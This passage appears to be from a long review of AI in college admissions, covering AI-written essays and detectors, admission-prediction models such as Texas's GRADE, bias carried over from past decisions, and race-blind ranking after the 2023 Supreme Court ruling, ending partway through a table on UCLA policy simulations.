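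Suspicion that an essay was written with AI seems to lower its rating, whether or not the suspicion is correct. After adjusting for the machine score and the applicant's record, each step up the six-point suspicion scale went with a rating about 0.11 points lower, or roughly half a point from one end of the scale to the other. Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, whether the essay really was AI-written made no measurable difference. An applicant who naturally writes like a chatbot would apparently be marked down as much as one who pasted in a chatbot's essay.

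Evidence from medicine points to a smaller penalty or none. Spies and colleagues cite a study in which readers could not tell human from AI essays and gave the AI ones slightly higher marks. In their own data, GPTZero's rating of an essay was not significantly associated with interviews or acceptance. But that analysis included only 79 accepted applicants, and the odds of acceptance for an essay rated fully human could have been anywhere from half to three times the odds for one rated certain to involve AI. The result is therefore compatible with a penalty like the one Isley and colleagues estimated.

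### Who gains and who loses

The argument for AI help is that it gives everyone something only some families could buy. An applicant without a tutor can now get free feedback on a draft at any hour. The large gains in mechanics among international applicants fit this argument, and so does some of the evidence on income. In Lee and colleagues' data for 2023–24, 22.7% of fee-waiver applicants were in the highest band of estimated AI use, against 18.7% of other applicants. The medical school study found no such link with socioeconomic status.

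Using AI to write essays may hurt poorer applicants' chances of admission more than other applicants' chances. Lee and colleagues compared applicants with similar grades, test scores and schools, counting those on the waitlist as admitted. Among applicants without a fee waiver, an AI score of 0.13, the threshold for high use, was associated with 11% lower odds of admission than a score of zero. Among those with a waiver, the odds were 22% lower. Over the study period, the gap in admission rates between the two groups widened from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points. The researchers suggest that poorer applicants may leave more signs of AI in their essays, or that readers may distrust polished prose more when the rest of the application is modest.

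Both explanations are plausible, but the study has no data on what readers thought. The widening gap also coincided with the recovery from the pandemic and the 2023 Supreme Court ruling, and the groups had begun to diverge in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The estimated penalties are probably too high. Lee and colleagues adjusted for about ten characteristics, and a much fuller adjustment at the public policy programme removed four fifths of the apparent penalty. So AI has probably narrowed the gap in essay polish between richer and poorer applicants, but there is no good evidence that it has narrowed the gap in admissions.

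Detector errors could do more harm, particularly to people writing in a second language. Spies and colleagues cite research in which detectors mistook the work of non-native English writers for AI. At the medical school, applicants who needed a visa scored about nine percentage points lower for human authorship, but they may simply have used AI more. Isley and colleagues ran a cleaner test on essays from before ChatGPT and found no higher rate of false alarms for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring about current detectors, but it comes from a single programme.

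*AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026) describes the problem from the applicants' side. Anderson teaches writing to first-generation, low-income students, who mostly learn to use AI on their own. Some now want to study its prose style so they can avoid sounding like it. Anderson also cites a College Board study that found private schools were more than twice as likely as public ones to allow generative AI and have rules for it. Richer applicants can still hire consultants, and AI detectors don't check for that kind of help.

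### What colleges have done about it

The test-preparation company Kaplan (2025) surveyed more than 200 admissions officers and found that 68% of colleges had no policy on AI-written essays, 30% banned them and 2% allowed them. A year earlier, 25% had a ban. The Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud, according to Anderson, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas.

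Unenforced bans on AI seem to have little effect. In the public policy programme, more than half of the applicants used AI after signing a promise not to. The national application service for medical schools prohibited AI for 2023–24, but the next version of its form allowed it as long as the final essay truly reflected the applicant's own work and experiences.

Enforcing a ban with a detector would mean accusing some honest applicants. Even at the strict setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.8% of public policy applicants who applied before ChatGPT's release. At a college with 50,000 applicants who had all written their own essays, that rate would produce about 400 false accusations. Spies and colleagues advise against screening individuals and would use detectors only on the whole pool, for instance to find and replace a question that attracts a lot of AI writing. They also suggest that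 schools reconsider their extra essays, which applicants write quickly and in large numbers.

According to Shimabukuro (2026), the University of Pennsylvania tells applicants that an essay isn't ready if they couldn't explain in an interview how they arrived at it. Applicants apply this test to themselves. A college could check by interviewing them, but that would be hard at Berkeley's scale, and the German scholarship study showed how much an interviewer's rating can depend on the previous candidate.

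Lee and colleagues list other options, such as asking applicants to disclose AI help, giving essays less weight, or rewriting rubrics to reward specific experiences and reflection, which they think LLMs imitate less convincingly. This difference may not last as models improve, and chatbots can already invent plausible details. Readers would have to check such details against the letters and activities list, and many have only about ten minutes for the whole file.

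## Models trained to predict past admission decisions

One response to doubts about essays is to rely more on the rest of the application. Admission-prediction models already work mainly from grades, courses, activities and form responses. An office can use their predicted probabilities to decide which files to read first, which to read twice and which only to check.

### From a form to a probability

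In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) trained a model to predict past admission decisions at a selective US university. They started with 13,248 first-year applications from the 2019–20 season, excluding recruited athletes, and turned each into a row of numbers.

Some items, such as a grade average, are already numbers. An answer chosen from a list, such as intended major, becomes a set of columns, one for each possible answer, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Words and pairs of words from the typed descriptions of activities and honours also get columns, with higher values for those that are frequent in the applicant's text and rare in other applicants' text. Extra columns mark blanks, because an empty box can be informative. Each applicant is represented by 1,434 numbers,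 of which 888 come from lists, 171 are ordinary quantities and 375 come from text.

One more column holds the label, which was 1 for applicants the university admitted and 0 for those it denied or waitlisted and those who withdrew. The program fits a rule that predicts the label from the other 1,434 numbers. Logistic regression, the simplest method, converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability of admission. A sum of −2 becomes 12%, −1 becomes 27% and 0 becomes 50%.

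Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims used gradient-boosted decision trees instead. A decision tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether their class rank is above some level, and assigns a number to each resulting group. The program adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and converts the sum of their numbers into a probability. Trees can pick up combinations that a plain sum misses, so in principle they could learn that four advanced courses mean more at a school that offers five than at one that offers thirty. This model could not learn that because its data left out the school's name, the school's report and the transcript.

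### What the label records

Because the model is trained on past decisions, it picks up anything that affected them, including factors unrelated to an applicant's merit. At the University of Texas at Austin, a model of PhD admissions in computer science gave a lower probability of admission to applicants who wanted to study machine learning or robotics. Those fields attracted many well-qualified applicants, so each had a worse chance. The lower probabilities were probably accurate, but as a measure of merit they would have wrongly suggested that these applicants were weaker.

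The label can also combine different outcomes. In the data that Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims used, an applicant who withdrew after an offer elsewhere has the same label as one the university would never have admitted. Decisions also depend on who else applied, and *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) shows that this makes them harder to predict from one year to the next.

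A college could instead train a model on something closer to success, such as students' later grades. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) defends training on past decisions, arguing that its tool only helps an office divide its attention within its own process and that grades would capture just one of the things the office wants. For a model trained on past decisions, a prediction of 5% means only that the office has rarely admitted people with similar records, not that the applicant would struggle.

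### Seven years of GRADE

The Texas model was called GRADE, short for graduate admissions evaluator, and the computer science department used it from 2013 to 2019. In the early 1990s the department had about 200 PhD applicants a year and gave every file at least two full reviews. By 2013 it had 588 applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained GRADE, a logistic regression, on 1,467 applications from the previous four years.

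GRADE's inputs were test scores, grades, earlier universities, research area, preferred adviser and the words of the recommendation letters. Applicants came from 714 universities, too many to give each its own input, so GRADE used a single number for the past odds of admission from the applicant's university. The estimate starts at a typical rate and moves toward the university's own rate as it sends more applicants. For example, if the starting rate counts as ten imaginary applicants with one admitted, a university that had sent 20 applicants, 10 of whom got in, would have an estimated rate of 11 in 30, or 37%. A university that had sent one applicant, who was rejected, would have a rate of 1 in 11, or 9%. This was one of the most heavily weighted inputs, so the department's past decisions on a university's applicants directly affected the score of the next person to apply from there.

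Waters and Miikkulainen penalized large weights during training, which left only 58 of 427 columns with any weight. High undergraduate grades and a high quantitative test score raised the predicted probability of admission most. Letters with words such as "best", "award" and "research" also raised it, while letters with "good", "class" and "programming" lowered it. Personal statements did not improve the predictions, so the final version left them out. The model also had no data on publications, awards or the standing of the letter writers.

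GRADE converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, like those faculty gave, by ranking the applicant against past and present applicants. It also listed the two strongest and two weakest parts of each file. To judge one part, such as the quantitative score, the program replaced it with every other applicant's value and averaged the resulting probabilities. If an applicant's own probability was 30% and the average after swapping was 18%, the quantitative score counted as a strength worth 12 percentage points.

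In a 2012 trial, reviewers worked without seeing GRADE's scores. In 2013, the scores divided the applicants into 27 likely admits, 148 possible admits and 413 likely rejects. The nine committee members fully reviewed the possible admits. For the other two groups, they only checked the score against information GRADE did not have, and did a full review if they disagreed with the score. A second round of review covered 103 files, mostly near the cut-off, and the whole committee met to decide whom to admit.

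Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that GRADE cut reviewing time by 74%, from 549 hours to 145. The 145 hours cover 362 full reviews at 20 minutes each and 362 quick checks at four minutes each. The 549 hours are a projection that assumes full reviews took about a third longer under the old system, because reviewers had no scores or ranking to start from. If a full review had always taken 20 minutes, the old system would have needed about 405 hours. The estimate also leaves out 50 hours that some committee members spent on 150 full reviews their instructions did not call for. With both adjustments, GRADE saved about half the time, which is still a lot for nine professors.

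GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but the committee admitted only 92 applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have scored 84.4%, a difference of about 16 people. GRADE did much better at the extremes. It could pick out about half of the rejected applicants, roughly 250 people, with almost no applicants who were later admitted among them. However, 413 files got only a quick check because they were suspected of being weak, so about 160 of them lay outside the range where a low score was nearly always right. The committee had also seen the scores before deciding, which may have raised the agreement between GRADE's predictions and its decisions.

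The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, but few outsiders noticed until that December, when its creators gave an online talk to physicists at the University of Maryland. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, had criticized the system on Twitter the day before. During the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out, citing the "potential to encode bias" in such systems. A spokesperson later gave another reason, that changes in the data and software had made it hard to maintain. The university would not tell The Register whether applicants had known about GRADE.

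It is also unclear how often the department retrained GRADE. Waters and Miikkulainen expected each year's decisions to be added to the training data. But Inside Higher Ed reported that during the Maryland talk, Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department there, told them that they seemed to have built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013 and used the model ever since. Without retraining, the model would have kept copying an old committee while the field and the applicants changed, but retraining would have meant learning from decisions that its own scores had influenced.

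### Why accuracy and AUC are not enough

GRADE's 87.1% accuracy is hardly comparable with the 78.3% of a model from the University of California, Irvine, because their baselines differ. In *Machine Learning with Keyword Analysis for Supporting Holistic Undergraduate Admissions*, Martinez Neda (2022) trained the Irvine model on 4,442 Californian applicants to computer science. About half of them had the positive label, so always guessing the same answer would be right about 50% of the time. The Irvine model beat that baseline by about 28 points, while GRADE beat its own by less than three.

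The Irvine model had an AUC of 0.871. AUC doesn't depend on how common the label is, which makes it easier to compare across colleges, but it still matters what the label is. Martinez Neda trained the Irvine model to predict whether an applicant got the top score from the university's readers, although Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims list the work among attempts to predict admission. Half of the applicants got the top score, while computer science and related programmes admitted fewer than one in five. Even if the model predicted the scores perfectly, the university would still have to reject most of the applicants predicted to get the top score.

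Martinez Neda wanted the model to catch readers' mistakes. Two readers score every Irvine application, and a third steps in when their scores differ by too much. An application would also get an extra reading when the model's prediction was far from the readers' average. The model was 78.3% accurate, which means it differed from the readers on about 960 of the 4,442 files. Rereading all of those would take a lot of work, and whether it would be worthwhile depends on how often the readers were wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't measure this, because it counts every disagreement as the model's error. The university could find out by having senior staff reread the disputed files, mixed with others, without knowing which were which.

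Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims object that most studies report performance figures without comparing the model with what the admissions office does now or explaining how anyone would use it. Abbadi and colleagues still led with accuracy in 2025.

### Replacing test scores as the first sort

The university that Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims studied sorted applications into Top, Middle and Bottom pools, mainly by SAT or ACT score. Readers started with the Top pool but still read every file. When the pandemic made test scores optional, the university could no longer rely on them for sorting. The researchers asked whether a model that didn't use SAT or ACT scores could replace the old method, which served as their baseline for comparison.

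The researchers trained the model on 80% of the files and tested it on the other 2,650, which included 309 applicants the university had admitted. The SAT-based method had put 1,509 of the test files, or 57%, in its Top pool, so for a fair comparison the researchers made the model's top pool the 1,509 applicants with the highest predicted probabilities. A random pool of that size would have included about 176 of the 309 admits. The SAT-based pool included 255 (82.5%) and the model's included 284 (91.9%). The SAT-based Bottom pool included about 30 admits, and the model's included 14.

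An office that used the model to decide whom to read first would have read the applications of 29 more of its eventual admits early. The test may even have favoured the old method, because readers had begun with the SAT-based Top pool and could see the scores. If either affected their decisions, the admitted class would lean towards that pool.

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing or adding inputs to see what changed. The percentages for URM applicants, women and alumni children are the share of each applicant group that they make up.

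| Group | Admits found | URM | Women | Alumni children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,650 test applicants | all 309 | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| SAT-based top pool | 255 | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Main model's top pool | 284 | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Without SAT subject tests | 284 | 23.5% | 40.0% | 5.2% |
| With SAT/ACT scores added | 286 | 20.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
| Without sensitive attributes | 269 | 14.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
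| Applicants the university admitted | all 309 | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

Adding the main test scores barely changed how many admitted applicants the model identified. The rest of the application form seems to have already contained most of the information in the scores that would help predict the university's decisions.

Without the sensitive attributes, the model found 15 fewer admits, a drop from 91.9% to 87.1% that is only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significantly better than the SAT-based sort. The makeup of the top pool changed much more clearly. The pool had about 125 fewer URM applicants and about 128 fewer women, and the URM share fell to exactly that of the applicants as a whole.

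The researchers removed race, sex, gender identity, first-generation status, parents' education, family income, religion, age, citizenship and region all at once, so the ablation can't show which of them mattered (later studies have isolated race). They left in another contested attribute, having a parent who attended the university, and the share of alumni children in the top pool did not change. The university had admitted a diverse class while it could still consider race, and the main model reproduced part of that pattern, so the model's diverse pool is not independent evidence that the program was fair.

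### Pools instead of probabilities

Calibration also matters to an office that wants to use the predictions. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims sorted the test files by predicted probability of admission and divided them into ten pools of 265. In each pool, they compared the average predicted probability with the share of applicants the university had admitted. The two were close, with a correlation of 0.998 across the pools. The match was nearly as good for women and for URM applicants separately.

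Even so, the researchers would show readers only an applicant's pool, not the applicant's own probability, because the model lacks information that would settle many cases. In a pool with a 90% admission rate, for example, perhaps nine in ten applicants were certain to be admitted and the tenth was certain to be rejected because of a letter the model never received. No one in that pool would have had a 90% chance. The test results are consistent with this explanation. Most rejected applicants had probabilities near zero, while those of admitted applicants were spread across the whole range, so the university evidently saw strengths in many of them that were not in the data.

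An office that uses pools can also tell readers that each one contains people worth admitting. It can set itself a target, such as doubling the admission rate in the lower pools by looking harder for unusual strengths. But the pool number still appears next to the applicant's name, and a busy reader may well take "Pool 3" as a low mark.

The study has other limits. The training and test files came from the same season, so it could not show how the model would do a year later. The model had no recommendation letters or essays written for the university, and of the remaining free text, including other essays, it used only the activities and honours entries. No reader used the predictions, so the comparison with the SAT-based sort was a simulation.

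In later work at the same university, Lee, Alvero and colleagues trained two models on slightly different past seasons and tested them on other files. The AUCs were about 0.87 and 0.88 on regular applications from 2020–21, but 0.81 and 0.82 on the following season's early-decision files. Some of that drop may be due to the different round rather than the passage of time. Although the models were about equally accurate, they placed 73.2% of 19,545 new applicants in different deciles, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 deciles. This disagreement supports the warning against reading much into one person's prediction.

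The university then showed its admissions officers one of the two scores, chosen at random, beside each real application. When the models disagreed, applicants whose officers saw the higher score were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because every officer saw a score, the experiment can't show whether showing officers a score changed who got in.

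### Do the models preserve bias or expose it?

Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that today's racism is being built into future algorithms. The strongest case against these models comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used a program to choose applicants for interview from 1982 to 1986. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*, a member of staff built the program from past admission data, and the school relied on it once it matched 90–95% of the selection panel's choices. Two lecturers then reported to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality that the program disadvantaged women and people with non-European names, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 editorial *A blot on the profession*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview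 because of their sex or race. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations and changed its procedures (Hansard, *St Georges Medical School*, 1988).

Sixty people are 3% of 2,000, less than the 5–10% of cases in which the program and the panel differed. The match rate that had persuaded the school to trust the program therefore can't show whether the program copied the panel's bias or added its own.

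Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) showed in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that a model can copy bias from the scores it is trained on. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as the true scores. They then added points to the men's scores and subtracted the same number, on average, from the women's. They trained a model on the altered scores using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a text model produces to represent a document's content. The model never received the applicants' gender as an input. As the artificial advantage for men grew, women's share of the top 20% fell, reaching about zero at the largest setting. The average true score of the top 20% also fell.

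The model could do this because the embeddings contained information about gender, which a classifier could predict from them with an AUC of 0.996. To measure how much of the injected bias the model reproduced, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each file, with different names, pronouns and similar cues. In theory, the extra gap between the two versions should be 0.91 times the gap in the altered scores, so a two-point penalty for women would add about 1.8 points. The measured gaps broadly agreed. Removing the cues didn't solve the problem, because a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.81.

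The injected bias was artificial, and the largest setting was extreme, a five-point gap on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. But a smaller bias in the labels would pass through to the model's predictions in the same proportion.

Defenders reply that a model at least makes the pattern in a committee's decisions visible, because anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression. At Irvine, essays that mentioned mental health or social media had slightly lower predicted scores, and an office that saw this could ask its readers why. Risto Miikkulainen used a similar argument to defend GRADE. When the developers added gender and ethnicity as inputs, the program gave them zero weight, which he took as evidence that reviewers had not used them.

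That inference is weak. The penalty that kept GRADE simple sets an input's weight to zero when it adds too little information beyond the other inputs, and inputs such as the university attended or the wording of a letter can carry information about race and gender. Graduate grades also got zero weight, but this was not taken to mean that professors ignored them. A better check would have compared scores and errors between groups, but Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias at Cornell, told Inside Higher Ed that he was surprised to find no sign of such an audit.

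Models can also show a bias that the office never had. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, modelled six years of direct admission decisions on 19,500 applicants to a science school in Indianapolis. The school had decided by grades and test scores, or by grades and readiness for mathematics when an applicant sent no scores. Without test scores, the model predicted 80% of decisions correctly, and gender and first-generation status became its most important inputs after grades. The school's rule used neither, so the model was probably using them in place of the missing scores. It wrongly rejected non-white and first-generation applicants more often than others, and wrongly admitted white applicants more often.

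Isley and colleagues saw something similar before they altered any scores. Their model rated the female version of a file slightly higher than the male one, yet the officers' scores showed no significant gender gap after adjustment for a detailed list of qualifications. They think the embeddings missed some qualifications that were related to gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. An office that audits a model therefore has to give it most of the information the readers had. Otherwise the office may blame the readers for a gap caused by missing data, or overlook a gap that the missing data hide.

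Isley and colleagues suggest changing the inputs. With the programme's admissions staff, they listed 396 features that officers consider relevant, such as coursework, work experience and the content of letters, and had a large language model score each file on them. A model that used only these features passed on almost none of the injected bias and chose stronger and more balanced classes. The test suited the method, because the officers' original scores served as the ground truth and were based on much the same criteria. The method also fails when the bias favours one of the listed features. When the researchers added a reward for economics, business and engineering majors to the labels, the quality of the chosen class fell as the reward grew.

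The reply does hold for the most important comparison in practice, which is with the sorting rule a model would replace. The SAT-based Top pool was 8.7% URM while the admitted class was 26.9%, so readers found many of their eventual admits further down the pile. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims found this gap by comparing the two methods. But an office also has to choose which past seasons to train a model on. In the later study at the same university, adding one older season to the training data moved URM and first-generation applicants up the ranking by about half a decile on average, with no change in the method.

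## What happens to diversity when a model cannot see race

Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, a college that ranks applicants by machine has had to leave race out of the model. When race is removed, the training program refits the weights on all the other inputs, so any applicant's place in the ranking can change. The effect depends on what the model predicts. A model of college grades loses information that helps interpret an applicant's record, while a model of past admission decisions loses a factor that officers used to weigh directly.

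### The same record can mean different things

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, studied the loss of information with a national survey of Americans who entered eighth grade in 1988. They kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. Their models used high-school records and the survey's own tests to predict whether a student's college average would fall below 2.75, roughly a B minus. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students fell below that mark.

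The researchers then simulated a college that ranks white and Black students on separate lists and decides how far down each list to go. Going further down the list of Black students makes the class more diverse but also raises the share of the class with low grades. To compare models fairly, they held that share at 14%. The class was 19% Black when the model used race as an input and 7% Black when it did not. With another version, which adjusted the high-school data so that both groups had the same averages, the class was 11% Black. Black students made up about 10% of the whole sample.

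Every version of the simulated college used race to build its lists, so the gap between 19% and 7% comes from how well each model ordered the students within a list. High-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. A model without race as an input had to fit one rule to everyone, and because there were nine white students for every Black student, that rule mostly described white students. If an extra 100 points on a test went with a college average 0.3 higher among white students but only 0.1 higher among Black students, a single rule would put Black students with high scores too far up the list and those with low scores too far down. Kleinberg and colleagues found Black students whom the race-blind model placed in one of the riskiest tenths but the race-aware model correctly placed in the safest tenth.

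I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages, because these students went to college in the 1990s, only 469 of them were Black, and a 2.75 GPA can mean different things at different colleges. But the mechanism is general, and it undermines the idea that leaving race out of a forecast can only make it fairer.

### Essays and letters as a substitute

Most admissions models predict past decisions. Until 2023, officers at many selective colleges could directly favour URM applicants in those decisions. Once race is removed from the inputs, a model can reproduce that preference only through other inputs that distinguish URM applicants from the rest.

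*Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (Lee, Thymes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an applicant's essays and letters could do this. The researchers used 14,915 applications to a selective US university from 2022–23, the last season before the ruling. Each file had a personal essay, two essays written for the university (the "writing supplements") and letters from two teachers. One supplement let applicants choose a question about their identity. The researchers turned the texts into weighted word counts and 20 topics for each type of document. They trained ten models, with and without 13 inputs on race and gender, and tested them on 2,983 files. Their top pool was the 10% of these applicants with the highest predicted probabilities, about 298 people.

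| Text given to the model | AUC with race and gender | AUC without | URM share of top 10% with race and gender | URM share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.809 | 64.2% | 16.1% |
| Personal essay | 0.887 | 0.804 | 64.2% | 16.7% |
| Writing supplements | 0.887 | 0.829 | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Teachers' letters | 0.884 | 0.796 | 61.5% | 14.7% |
| All text | 0.892 | 0.821 | 64.2% | 21.4% |

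Removing race and gender from the model cut the number of URM applicants in its top pool from 191 to about 48. Adding all the text raised the number by about 16, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Applicants the university had admitted made up 19.1% of the race-blind model's top pool, down from 29.1%.

The texts contained much more information about gender than about race. Adding the letters raised the share of women in the race-blind top pool from 45.8% to 57.5%, presumably because teachers write "she" and "her". Few letters include a student's race. The supplements, where applicants could write about their identity, improved the AUC most.

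Lee, Thymes and colleagues expected large language models to extract more from essays than word counts do, and they are probably right. The embeddings that Isley and colleagues used still revealed an applicant's gender after the researchers had removed names and pronouns, and a strong text model might well infer race from an identity essay. But a model that restored the old ranking by inferring race would do what the ruling forbids.

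### A ranking built like the one in use

The fullest test is *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on all 59,833 regular-round applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused university over four seasons, from 2019–20 to 2022–23. The admissions office already used a model's predictions, instead of test scores, to order applications for reading. A seasonal reader and then a staff member still reviewed every file.

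The researchers built a similar model, trained it on the first three seasons and tested it on the 15,540 applicants of the fourth, of whom the university admitted 5%. The model used everything that applicants entered in the Common App form but no transcripts or letters. The top pool was the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted probabilities, about 3,100 people. The researchers then retrained the model without the 12 inputs on race and ethnicity. For comparison, they trained another version without the intended major and a third without 29 inputs that applicants cannot control, including race, sex, family education, fee-waiver status and type of school.

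| Group | URM | Low-income | First-generation | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| Top 20%, all inputs | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Top 20%, without race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Top 20%, without major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Top 20%, without uncontrollable inputs | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Removing race took roughly 1,000 URM applicants out of the top pool. Before that, the pool's URM share had been close to the 51% among students the university admitted. The low-income share fell too, although the model still had applicants' fee-waiver status. Removing the other uncontrollable inputs cut the low-income share to half its original level. A college that removes every background characteristic to try to be neutral therefore loses economic diversity that the ruling did not require it to give up.

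The size of the top pool affects these numbers. The URM share fell much less when Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims removed sensitive attributes from their model, but their top pool held 57% of applicants. Lee, Harvey and colleagues repeated their analysis with other cut-offs and found that the gap narrows as the pool widens. It has to, because a pool containing everyone has the same makeup under any ranking.

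Applicants in the top pool are not guaranteed admission. After talking to the admissions office, the researchers assume that officers add good applicants to the class as they read, so the class may be full before they reach equally good files later in the order. That is plausible, but the researchers could not measure how much reading order changes decisions. At an office that reads every file twice, the effect on the admitted class is probably smaller than the fall from 53% to 20%.

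### How much of a ranking is chance

Lee, Harvey and colleagues also asked whether the same applicants would reach the top pool if the office had trained its model on slightly different data. They trained the model 1,000 times, each time on a new random draw from the old files in which some files appeared more than once and others not at all. They then counted how many of the 1,000 models put each applicant in the top pool.

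They summarized the counts with a measure called self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about an applicant:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × M₀ × M₁ / (M × (M − 1))

M is the number of models, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top pool, and M₀ the number that leave her out. Suppose M₁ is 900 and M₀ is 100. The 1,000 models form 499,500 pairs, and the two models disagree in 90,000 of them (900 × 100), or about 18%. Her self-consistency is the share of pairs that agree, about 0.82. It would be 1 if all the models agreed and about 0.5, the lowest possible value, if they split evenly.

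The researchers counted an applicant's outcome as consistent if the measure was at least 0.95, which requires about 975 of the 1,000 models to agree. By that standard, 60% of applicants were consistently outside the top pool and 9% were consistently in it. The outcomes of the other 31% depended on which old files the random draw included. Since the pool always holds 20% of applicants, more than half its places in any run went to people whom some other run would have left out.

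When race was removed from the models, the share of applicants consistently placed in the pool fell from 9% to 5%, and the share with arbitrary outcomes rose from 31% to 42%. Outcomes became less consistent for white, Asian and Hispanic applicants. They became slightly more consistent for Black applicants, because the race-blind models more reliably left them out of the pool.

The 9% figure sounds worse than it is. It counts the outcome for the woman whom 900 of 1,000 models put in the pool as arbitrary, though most people would call her a safe choice. Any cut-off also leaves some applicants close to the line, and human readers are hardly more consistent, since Berkeley's gave the same verdict on a file only 65% of the time. An office could remove most of the randomness by averaging many models, an approach Lee, Harvey and colleagues mention for future work. The averaged list would barely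 change from run to run, although the applicants just above and just below the line would still be nearly indistinguishable. An office therefore shouldn't treat a place just outside the top pool as a judgment on the applicant.

### Whether academic merit stays the same

The paper's title states that ending affirmative action harms diversity without improving academic merit. The evidence on merit is that removing race from the model raised the average test percentile in the top pool only from 97.0 to 97.8, roughly from 1480 to 1490 on the SAT, and hardly changed the share of the pool whom the university had admitted or waitlisted. There are reasons to doubt both measures.

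An average of test percentiles hides differences among the strongest scorers, because percentiles are compressed near the top. An SAT score of about 1510 is at the 98th percentile, so every score from there to a perfect 1600 falls within the last two points. The average also includes people who were in the pool under both models, which dilutes the difference between those who entered and those who left. The URM share fell by 33 points, so at least a third of the places went to different applicants. If the overall average rose by 10 SAT points, the newcomers scored up to about 30 points higher than the people they replaced, which is still a modest difference but up to three times the rise in the average.

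Missing scores are a bigger problem, because about 32% of the applicants in the test season had no score on file and the averages leave them out. Applicants who can choose whether to submit scores tend to send good ones and withhold poor ones. If URM applicants withheld scores more often, the race-aware pool's average would be inflated more than the other pool's, and the true gap would be wider. The published figures don't include reporting rates by race, so nobody outside the study can check this.

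The other measure is agreement with the office's past decisions, which the model was trained to predict. Lee, Harvey and colleagues concede that using it amounts to endorsing those decisions. They included waitlisted students along with admitted ones partly because race seems to have influenced waitlisting less than admission. Of the students the university admitted or waitlisted, 21% were URM, compared with 51% of those it admitted, and both groups had equally high test scores.

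The evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. Removing race from the model greatly changed the racial makeup of the top pool but only slightly changed its test scores. Whether the applicants who entered the pool would have earned better grades is unknown, because neither measure covers students' performance in college. Kleinberg and colleagues did follow students into college, and they found that the model that included race made better predictions.

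### The price of reaching diversity indirectly

A college that cannot use race could instead favour characteristics more common among URM applicants. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) is the best-documented case. A state ban on affirmative action, Proposition 209, took effect with the class entering in 1998. According to the university's own brief, *The impact of Proposition 209 and access-oriented UC admissions policies*, URM admissions fell at every campus, most at Berkeley and UCLA. In 2006, after protests over the small number of Black students, UCLA adopted holistic review.

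Before the change, some readers scored academics and others scored an applicant's personal qualities and "life challenges". Afterwards, two readers each gave one score for the whole file, and some applicants got a supplemental review. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) compared decisions before and after the change, using public records on more than 100,000 applicants. The share of admitted students who were Black rose from 2.3% to 3.7%.

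Most of the changes in who got into UCLA did not contribute to the increase in Black and Hispanic admissions. Zitzewitz estimates that the new process moved about 3,700 places from one applicant to another, with a net gain of only 413 for Black applicants and 309 for Hispanic applicants. Most of the rest moved between applicants of the same race. The admission rate for applicants with high SAT scores whose parents had not gone beyond high school fell from 76% to 67%. The new class was also weaker by the standards UCLA had applied before 2006. The decline was four to five times as large as it would have been if UCLA had kept its old process and given underrepresented minority applicants enough extra credit to admit the same number of them.

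That "cost" measures quality by the university's earlier weights, so any deliberate change of priorities counts as a loss. The new class had better grades and lower test scores than the old weights would have produced, and a college may reasonably prefer that.

UCLA may not have been fully race-blind either. After 2006, Black applicants had about three times the odds of admission of white applicants with similar recorded scores, grades and family background. The data lack some things readers would know, such as the applicant's high school, intended major and whether a single parent raised them, so the gap doesn't prove that readers used race. Zitzewitz therefore also simulated a college that gives no weight to race and reaches the same Black share only by favouring applicants whose other characteristics make it more likely that they are Black.

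| Simulated policy, 2007–09 applicants | Black | Hispanic and Native American | Average SAT (out of 2400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No racial preference | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2011 |
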